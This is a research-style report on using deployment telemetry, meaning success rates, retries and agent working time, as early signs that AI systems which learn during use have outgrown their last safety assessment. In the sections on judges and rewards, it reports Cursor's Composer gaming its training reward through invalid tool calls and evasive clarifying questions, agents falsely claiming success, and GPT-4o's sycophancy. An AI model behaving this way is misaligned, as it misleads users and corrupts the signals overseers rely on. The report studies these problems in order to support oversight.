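# Task success in deployed AI systems as an early sign of growing capability

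## Why a deployed AI system can outgrow its last safety assessment

Developers of powerful AI systems usually test them before release for capabilities that could enable severe harm, such as advanced cyberattacks, weapons assistance or automated AI research. The results help them decide whether to release a system and which safeguards to use. Most of this testing is based on the assumption that a system won't change after release. But some systems now change during use by storing notes from past work, saving procedures for later, or continuing to train on what users do. Such a system may become able to do tasks it failed in the developer's tests. The operator has a running record of which tasks the system completes, how often users retry and how long it works without help. The question is whether that record can reveal growing capability early enough to prompt new safety tests.

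### What an assessment establishes

A capability assessment is a set of experiments on one system in one configuration. Testers run benchmarks (fixed sets of scored problems), assign longer tasks that require tools, and have experts try to get dangerous help from the system (red-teaming). A success shows that the system can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with the prompts, tools and effort that these testers used. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because the most a model can do has become so hard to find.

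Even a thorough assessment applies to real use only if users get the system that the testers examined. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) expresses this formally. Let x be a request and z the system's internal state, which includes its memories and its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). The system draws its answer from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same request has the same distribution of answers for every user at any time. If the system keeps learning, z depends on what has happened to it since release, and a test at release covers only the initial state.

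Outsiders often cannot confirm that a deployed system is the version that was evaluated, even if the system does not learn. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers. None both linked a published evaluation to the version users reach and clearly explained when a change in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation.

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 blog post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to contrast systems with frozen weights and systems that learn during deployment. In the usual life cycle, the developer trains CodeBot, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it. The developer may train a second version some months later, and evaluates that one before users see it. If CodeBot instead learns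 during deployment, its weights change as users accept suggestions, reject them or correct mistakes, and after six months they differ from the weights the evaluators examined. Suppose the evaluators had found CodeBot of limited use for exploiting software vulnerabilities. Security researchers then discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns exploitation techniques from those conversations. The evaluation no longer describes the deployed system, even though nobody attacked CodeBot or set out to teach it these techniques.

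Barez explicitly leaves memory out of the example. An operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This difference matters for repair, but it matters less for whether an old test still holds. If a system with its notes can do what the tested system could not, the test result is out of date, even if the weights have not changed. Barez also thought in January that continual learning in the weights was still some way off for frontier models, although Cursor, which makes a code editor, now trains its Composer model continually.

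### Three reasons for rising success

A learning deployment is a deployed system whose behaviour keeps changing through stored memory, saved skills or further training. Memory and saved skills do not change the model's weights. Instead, the system saves information after a task, such as a fact about a database or a piece of code that worked, and a later session loads it into the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which surveys these designs, recommends a matched comparison between the system with its accumulated memory and the same system with its memory reset before attributing any gain to memory. An operator with a copy of the stored memory can do this fairly easily.

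Continued training changes the model's weights. What the model learns this way takes up no room in its context and may carry over to tasks unlike those it trained on, but it is hard to inspect or undo. Measuring the effect of this training requires comparing the updated model with a saved copy of the earlier weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot guarantee that it will still behave as its developers intend after an update. This supports retesting updated models, but the proof concerns behavior and does not show that updates make models more capable.

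Task success can also rise without any change to the system, because users learn to give it better instructions. An accountant who asks an assistant to "reconcile the accounts" might get a muddled result. Ten weeks later, the same accountant might attach the ledger, name the period and split the job into parts, and the assistant might get it right. A log showing only completed tasks would look the same if the assistant itself had improved. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists this kind of adaptation by users among the reasons the evidence behind an approval decays.

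This apparent growth can still be a concern. If users get an unchanged system to do more than its assessors did, the assessment was too low from the start. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that developers try to anticipate scaffolds, the tools and instructions that people build around a model, but cannot predict every use. A developer might therefore want to reassess in this case too, to correct the old estimate.

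### Experiments on memory with fixed weights

Two experiments from 2026 isolate the effect of memory. The better controlled one, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a stream of related tasks in each of four environments. The model had to fix bugs in one code repository (22 tasks), manage files through a suite of apps (21), take measurements in a simulated laboratory (22) and repair queries on one database (44). The baseline model started every task afresh, while the memory version had transcripts and outcomes of its own earlier attempts in its context. The most successful rule for choosing which attempts to keep was to store at most one successful attempt per task until space ran out.

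The researchers scored the model's 16 parallel attempts at each task before the model could learn anything from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier, different tasks. They ran each stream in five different orders and also tested a reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts the weights to favour the more successful attempts. The table gives average success rates in per cent from Mirtaheri and colleagues, all measured with that same memory rule.

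| Environment | No learning | Memory only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| File management | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| Database queries | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

Memory alone added about 21 percentage points on average, well over twice the gain from training alone, but only four points on the database tasks. Records of the attempts show that with memory, the model spent fewer turns looking up code, documentation and its surroundings and finished sooner, which may explain the gain. It had learned to work in a particular environment, which is narrower than becoming a better programmer. On the database tasks, it also increasingly submitted answers without running a query first, and wrong submissions rose along with correct ones.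 An operator who watched only completion times would have overestimated the improvement. Retrieval has also helped in a physical task. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a pre-registered study of an agent reaching for a target, it nearly tripled success with the same weights.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) of The Memory Company tested their company's product in a setting closer to commercial use. Their agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. The memory store began empty. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule for next time. With memory, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.7% success over the four rounds, compared with 24.8% without it. Mistral Large averaged 17.0% with memory and 6.4% without. When Mistral Large was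 told only whether it had succeeded, it reached 10.3%. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while its success without memory stayed flat.

The obvious objection is that the agents were storing answers to questions they would see again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that each model also improved when it read rules the other had written. This only partly answers the objection, because the model reading those rules was working on the same 97 tasks. Their own discussion of limitations gives a stronger reason for doubt. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round success was no better than without memory. Lessons from one task therefore seem to have helped little with the next. The experiment is good evidence that a system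 can improve at jobs that recur, as many real jobs do, but weak evidence of any broader growth.

Nor does adding memory guarantee improvement. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built tasks in six domains, including disease forecasting and software engineering, in which experience ought to help. They compared each system with itself running without memory and divided the gain by the room left for improvement:

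(score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best system captured 25.4% of that room for improvement by keeping its whole history in context. Systems designed to manage memory did worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly condensed its notes; its performance first rose, then fell below that of the same model with no memory. Memory can also change how safely a model behaves. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave 11 models a record of past "successes", and ten of them behaved unsafely more often.

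A safety assessment has to cover a model together with its stored notes, because users work with both. This holds even if the model itself has not become more capable. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that a model with an external store remains a novice with good notes, and that it loses its new competence when nobody supplies them. That seems right about the model, but the same paper accepts that the combined system may improve substantially.

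### Telemetry, triggers and indicators

Deployment telemetry is data recorded while a system is in real use, such as completions, errors, retries, interruptions and working time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts what developers can learn after release into data on how others integrate and use the model, data from particular applications, and reports of impacts and incidents. Telemetry falls mostly into the first two categories. The simplest telemetry figure is the task success rate, the share of attempted tasks that achieved the user's goal, as judged by a stated measure.

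A full reassessment repeats all the hazardous-capability tests, with serious effort to draw out the system's best performance. A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges the developer to reassess when it is met. A hypothetical trigger might require the developer to repeat the full tests within 30 days if success on long programming tasks rises ten points above its level at the last assessment. Some company policies and laws already contain reassessment rules. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives every approval an expiry date and a list of conditions that would void it. Monitoring between reassessments avoids the need to rerun every test continuously.

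A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, as dark clouds gather before rain, and a lagging indicator changes after it. A confirmed report that someone used a deployed AI system to break into a company's network is a lagging indicator of the system's hacking ability. Rising success at ordinary programming would be a leading indicator if it reliably came before that ability. The lead time is the interval between the signal's rise and the system reaching a hazardous level of ability.

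### The case for usage signals

The simplest argument for tracking task success is cost. Operators already collect much of the telemetry every day to bill customers and fix faults. Testing a system's behaviour is expensive, as the post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, so it happens at checkpoints, and a system can change a good deal between them. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every change when it adapts often and separately to each user. If a thousand customers each have their own memory store, they are in effect using a thousand slightly different systems. An assessment examines a few of these at most, while telemetry can in principle cover them all.

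Usage data also reflects real work, including the messy files and partly stated goals that benchmarks tend to leave out. Barez warns that under constant testing, a system that learns from everything it encounters may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting any safer. Usage data avoids this problem. Barez would prefer to inspect a model's internal mechanisms after each batch of updates, but concedes that the tools for this do not exist yet. Even with those tools, checks on the weights would miss capability growth that comes from a memory store.

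One objection is that the underlying model may still limit what the system can do. Goemans and colleagues take this seriously, but answer that gains from outside the model still let more people achieve something dangerous. The experiments above fit a modest version of the objection, since memory made a small model much better at familiar work but wasn't shown to give it any wholly new kind of ability. If so, usage signals would matter most for systems that only narrowly passed their last assessment, because a moderate gain could be enough for them to exceed a safety threshold.

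The signal does not have to prove that a system has become dangerous. It only has to say when to look again, and a false alarm costs one unnecessary reassessment. Even this limited role depends on five premises:

1. **The data measure success.** A session that the log counts as complete must usually be one in which the user got what they wanted, and not one in which they gave up or accepted a wrong answer.
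2. **A rise reflects the system and not its users.** The figures must separate a system that has learned from users who have become more skilled, or who have started to bring it easier tasks.
3. **Ordinary success tracks hazardous ability.** Getting better at everyday programming or research must go along with getting better at the things that the safety tests look for.
4. **The signal comes early enough.** The lead time must be longer than the developer needs to notice the rise, run a full reassessment and act on the result.
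5. **Privacy limits leave the signal visible.** What the developer may lawfully and contractually see must include enough of the usage in which growth would appear.

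## How task success and retries are read from usage logs

The first of the five premises was that the data measure success. An operator's logs contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, the files it opened, the commands it ran and the output that came back, but they don't directly record whether the task succeeded. Someone has to infer from these events what the user wanted and whether they got it. At the scale of a commercial product, another AI model usually does this.

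Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes one such procedure in detail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied it to about 400,000 sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

### From a session to a score

A session is one conversation between a person and the agent. The person typically sends about four prompts, and each sets off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic kept only these interactive sessions. It left out runs started by another program or by a single typed command, and use through other companies' editors. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, so growth that appeared mainly in automated pipelines would not show in these figures.

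Next, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reads the whole transcript and classifies whether the person succeeded, partially succeeded, failed, or had no clear goal. This measure is called judged success. The calculation excludes sessions with no clear goal, about 7.7% of the sample.

Two more classifiers rate the evidence. One scores signs of success from 1 (a weak signal) to 5 (several hard signals), or records that there are none. Hard signals include passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation, and commits, which are changes saved to the project's history. The other scores signs of failure, such as error messages, failed tests, repeated attempts, and user objections to the output. A session counts as a verified success if the first model judged it successful and the session contains at least one hard signal.

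Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to fix a script that prints the wrong month on invoices. The first attempt breaks a test and the owner complains. The second attempt passes every test, and the agent commits the change. This session is a verified success, but it scores high for both success and failure, which is why Anthropic keeps the two scales separate. Suppose instead that the owner closes the window after the second attempt, before anyone has run the script or its tests. The judge may still mark the session as successful because the change looks right, and the invoices could be just as correct as in the first case, but there is no hard signal, such as a passing test, to confirm it.

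The success rate depends heavily on how success is measured. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached at least partial success 89% of the time and verified success 34% of the time. Much of that gap is probably good work that nobody confirmed. Managers had the highest verified success rate of the large occupational groups, and Anthropic suggests they may simply be more likely to say when they got what they asked for.

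### How far the checks go

Anthropic compared its classifiers' labels with telemetry that the product records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed lines added or deleted. This is good evidence that the classifier correctly identifies the kind of work in a session, but it is no evidence about success, since broken code also changes the line count. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. That is a fairly weak standard, and two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic did not treat human labels as the truth, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

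*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) measured success in an earlier sample by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts. Success was lower on tasks that would take a person longer, as it is on benchmarks. A meaningless score would be unlikely to show this pattern, so the result gives some indirect support for such scores. However, a measure that ranks easy and hard tasks correctly in one month can still drift over the following six months.

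*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to publish, allows a comparison between model and human ratings. A model rated each session from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them 50 or more. Two people rated 100 of the sessions, and their average rating was 50 or more for 88 of them. The overall level of the model's ratings therefore looks about right, although errors on individual sessions could cancel out. Human raters also cannot see what happened after a transcript ended.

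Even hard evidence, such as passing tests, can overstate success. The evaluation organisation METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, work on real software issues and scored the results with tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agent passed on 38% of the issues, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. Current agents are much stronger, so these numbers are out of date, but a submission can still pass tests without being usable. A measure of verified success would count many such submissions as successes.

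### What judge errors do to the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it accepts, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. If p is the true success rate, then, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out,

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers the successes the judge accepts, and the second covers the failures it wrongly accepts. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 60%, and the judge has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In every hundred tasks, the judge accepts 57 of the 60 successes and 12 of the 40 failures, so the observed success rate is 69%.

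The table starts from that case and changes one or two numbers at a time. All the values are invented.

| Case | True success | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Failures become more persuasive | 60% | 95% | 60% | 73% |
| System improves, judge unchanged | 70% | 95% | 70% | 75.5% |
| System improves, judge misses more successes | 70% | 85% | 70% | 68.5% |

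In the second case, the observed rate rises four points with no gain in ability. The last case is worse for a reassessment trigger, because the observed rate falls slightly even though the system has gained ten points, perhaps through valid methods that an older judge marks as incorrect. Even with a stable judge, a real gain of ten points appears as 6.5, so a trigger set at ten observed points would fire only after about 15 points of real growth.

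*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) helps show whether such error rates are realistic. It studied "false success", in which an agent reports a task as done when the records show that it isn't, for example by announcing a refund it never issued. The study mainly used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) were false successes. A judge that accepted all the false successes but caught every other failure would have a specificity of 64%, between the two values in the worked example.

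Real judges did badly on these cases. Advani tested five models with five kinds of prompt, and also gave them the full task specification. No judge had more than a 0.65 chance of ranking a randomly chosen true success above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. Judges scored conversations containing phrases that suggest completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. The ranking test leaves out failures that the agent admitted, which are presumably easier to spot, so it understates how well judges would do on ordinary traffic.

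Two of Advani's other results matter more for tracking a system over time. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% to 79% across model families, so this share may well be higher in one version of a system than in the version before it. The share also varied by setting. It was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the agent's work. A shift in usage between telecom and the other two kinds of task would change the judge's specificity even if the judge and the agent stayed the same.

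The problem may be smaller in real programming sessions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce built model judges to look for agents "overselling success" in 8,600 transcripts, many of them from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce found this in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. If that is right, oversold failures could currently add at most about two percentage points to a success rate. But really persuasive failures are the kind that model judges would miss.

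A developer that uses its own model as the judge might also worry about favouritism, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often judges accepted failed attempts at tasks on a phone. With the simplest judging method, GPT-5-mini accepted 37.5% of failures by an agent from its own family and 10.7% of failures by other agents. Part of that gap arose because the same-family failures were harder for other judges to spot too. The remaining gap was 11 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 21. Averaged over six judging methods, it was about two points and could easily have been zero. A Qwen judge was more lenient towards other families than towards its own.

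### Correcting the rate, and correcting it wrongly

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the starting numbers, this gives 0.39 ÷ 0.65, or 60%, which is correct. The operator gets the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of sessions whose true outcomes people have determined.

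A calibration set describes the judge's errors on only one version of the system. In the second case in the table, an operator who corrects the 73% with the old specificity gets 66%, which turns a false gain of four points in the uncorrected figures into one of six. Fiedler shows that this amplification grows as the judge gets worse, because the denominator gets smaller. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, that denominator was 0.09 when the judge, Mistral Large, graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. Sharing one calibration between those two models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

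Successive versions of one product are probably more alike than two models from different companies, so the danger is smaller, but an operator still has to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 70% to 60%, the operator would need about 350 known failures from each version. At a 40% failure rate, that means labelling nearly 900 sessions per version.

Requiring hard evidence doesn't remove the problem either. Counting only verified successes lets in few failures but misses many real successes. If this measure has a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 45%, and the true success rate is 60%, the observed rate is about 28%. Suppose an update then makes the agent run the tests and commit its work by default, so that more of the same successes leave evidence in the logs. If sensitivity rises to 60%, the observed rate rises to 37%, a gain of nine points, even though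 the agent is no better at solving the task.

### What fewer retries can mean

Retries can be counted without anyone having to judge the result, but a change in the count is hard to interpret. If users used to ask twice and now ask once, the system may have improved, but other changes could produce the same count.

An agent might attempt 100 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. If it gets the easy tasks right the first time and needs four retries for each hard one, it averages two retries per task.

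| What changes | Retries per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 100 |
| The system improves and hard tasks take two retries | 1.0 | 100 |
| Users give up on hard tasks after two retries | 1.0 | 50 |
| Users bring 75 easy tasks and 25 hard ones | 1.0 | 100 |

Operators can use the number of solved tasks to detect users who gave up, provided they record those users' sessions as failures. To tell whether the system improved or the tasks got easier, they also need some measure of how hard the tasks were.

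Users who give up can also disappear from the data. In SWE-chat, a session becomes public only when the developer commits something, so sessions whose output was abandoned entirely are missing. Baumann and colleagues estimate that their average success rating of 73.2 would fall to 65.9 if such sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. A company that hosts its own agent can see these sessions, because it logs them whether or not the user keeps the result. Anthropic counts a session as abandoned if it ran into trouble, the judge marked it as failed, and it produced no lines of code. Even so, a user who takes the problem to a competitor or finishes the job by hand stops sending messages, just as a satisfied user does.

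A retry is not always a sign of failure. In SWE-chat, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken after about 46% of prompts, yet most sessions still got high success ratings. Many people seem to start with a rough instruction and then refine it, and someone who becomes more ambitious may retry more while getting more done.

Web companies faced this problem long before AI agents. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again and the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results. Bing's management was aiming to increase its share of queries and its revenue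 per search, so the bug looked like a large success by its main measures.

Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, dealt with this by splitting the total into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The team wanted sessions per user to rise, reasoning that satisfied people come back. Queries per session was harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that people were struggling and a fall could mean that they had given up. The team therefore recommended reducing it only if users completed their tasks.

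The same condition applies to retries, and an operator of an AI agent can meet it more easily, because the transcript usually includes the user's goal, while a search log has only a few words. Return visits transfer less well from search to agents, because someone may come back to a coding agent either because it did good work yesterday or because that work has since broken.

### When the monitored signal is also the reward

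Before an operator trains a system on its usage logs, edits that stay in place and satisfied replies go along with success because good work tends to produce both. Training on these signals strengthens any behavior that raises them, which can include behavior other than good work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor continually trains its Composer model. Cursor deploys a version of the model and collects billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from its interactions with users. It converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result to catch anything that has got worse. If the tests look good, the new version goes live. The process takes about five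 hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other. The agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no baselines or margins of error. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users on its own. Because users were assigned at random, a change in who was using the product can't explain the results, but reward hacking could, since both measures are close to what the training rewards.

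Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes. A success rate that left out the same examples would also rise. A system with 60 successes and 40 failures scores 60%, but it would score 75% if half of the failures weren't counted.

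In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the changes it made to code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often the right thing to do, so any single transcript would have looked sensible. But Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the rate of editing was falling steeply, and changed the reward. Before that change, the share of edits that users kept could have gone up, because the agent was attempting only the safer ones.

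A model can pick up unwanted habits in training even without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, during which the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal and ignore its other tools. Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. When a model is trained on live use, these habits also enter the records that an operator would use to watch for growing capability.

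Frequent updates also make calibration harder. A new version every five hours comes to more than 30 a week, and no operator will label hundreds of failures for each. A weekly sample would be feasible, but it would average over all of that week's versions.

### Whether users expose the gaming

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users complain when their software doesn't work, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is by definition better.

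That last step assumes the point in dispute, because a reward that captured what users want could not be hacked. Their examples also give the argument limited support. They say that monitoring caught the fall in editing, but they do not say that users' complaints revealed either problem.

OpenAI has published a case in which user approval was a misleading signal. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

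Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Its A/B tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same signal helped both to train the model and to approve it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' favorable response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

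Cursor's argument partly holds. Wide use exposed the problem with GPT-4o within days, but the few numbers summarising users' reactions failed to show it, and a telemetry trigger would rely on numbers of that kind. Such a trigger would probably work better for programming than for conversation, because users enjoy flattery but not broken code. The GPT-4o episode also concerned the model's manner, so it doesn't show that measures of task success would mislead in the same way.

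But users can only complain about failures they notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call a failure invisible when the output is wrong or inadequate and the user doesn't react, or even says thank you. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the users least practised with AI, and 22.1% among the highly practised. Cursor's customers are presumably closer to the second group, so their reactions should be a more reliable signal. Even in that group, about one failure in five goes unreported, and training on users' reactions would count those failures as successes.

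SWE-chat tests Cursor's measure of persisting edits more directly. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the committed code, compared with 55.9% where people and the agent wrote the code together. By this measure, leaving everything to the agent works better, but the commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 detectable security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, about three times the rate of the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share of lines kept may reflect better-targeted work or less scrutiny by the user. An agent trained to make its edits persist could improve its score in either way.

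OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative evidence, even when its A/B tests look good. The nearest equivalent for an operator watching for capability growth is to sample sessions regularly and have people check the actual results, by running the software or asking the user some weeks later. The operator would keep these findings out of the training data.

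## How long agents work without human help

Success is difficult to judge, so an operator might prefer a measure that is easier to record, such as how long an agent works before a person steps in. Longer unattended runs seem to indicate a more capable agent, but time figures for AI agents measure several different things, and one can fall while another rises.

### Working time, human time and time horizon

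Elapsed working time is how long the agent runs. Anthropic measures it as turn duration, the time an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Human time is how long a person would need to do the same task without AI, so it describes the size of the task regardless of how fast the agent is. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its success rate is 50%.

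Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes writing a program that would take a programmer three hours. The working time is 20 minutes and the human time is three hours. Estimating the agent's time horizon requires many tasks of different lengths, including some that the agent fails.

Even careful readers confuse how long a task would take a human with how long an agent works on it. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its own researchers use agents. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek) correctly reported that more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) described them as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but an agent may have finished some of them in well under an hour.

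### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with clear success criteria that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. It then runs each agent six times on every task.

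Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here describes how success falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

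METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which would be half an hour in this example. The same two numbers, h and b, determine both horizons, so the horizons are not independent measurements. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because it makes the curve flatter.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could get a success rate close to 100% by assigning only those.

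The people METR times also start each task without prior context. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to much less than two hours of work for an experienced employee who already knows the code.

### Models have outgrown the tasks

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours at the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours less than three months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that last figure. She explains that the interval is wide because the test suite contains few very long tasks, the times humans need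 for them are more often guesses, and the newest models solve nearly everything in the suite.

In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. In the autumn METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but it based this judgment mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic.

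METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the rest of whose title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

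The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than their exact values, so they are still fairly useful for detecting growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

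However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different amounts of growth in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

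Measuring one model's time horizon takes METR at least one to two weeks. Cursor's Composer gets a new version about every five hours, so it could go through dozens of versions in that time. This is one reason to look for a similar measure in usage data, which accumulates as people use the model.

### Turn duration in Claude Code

The most detailed public data on working time comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

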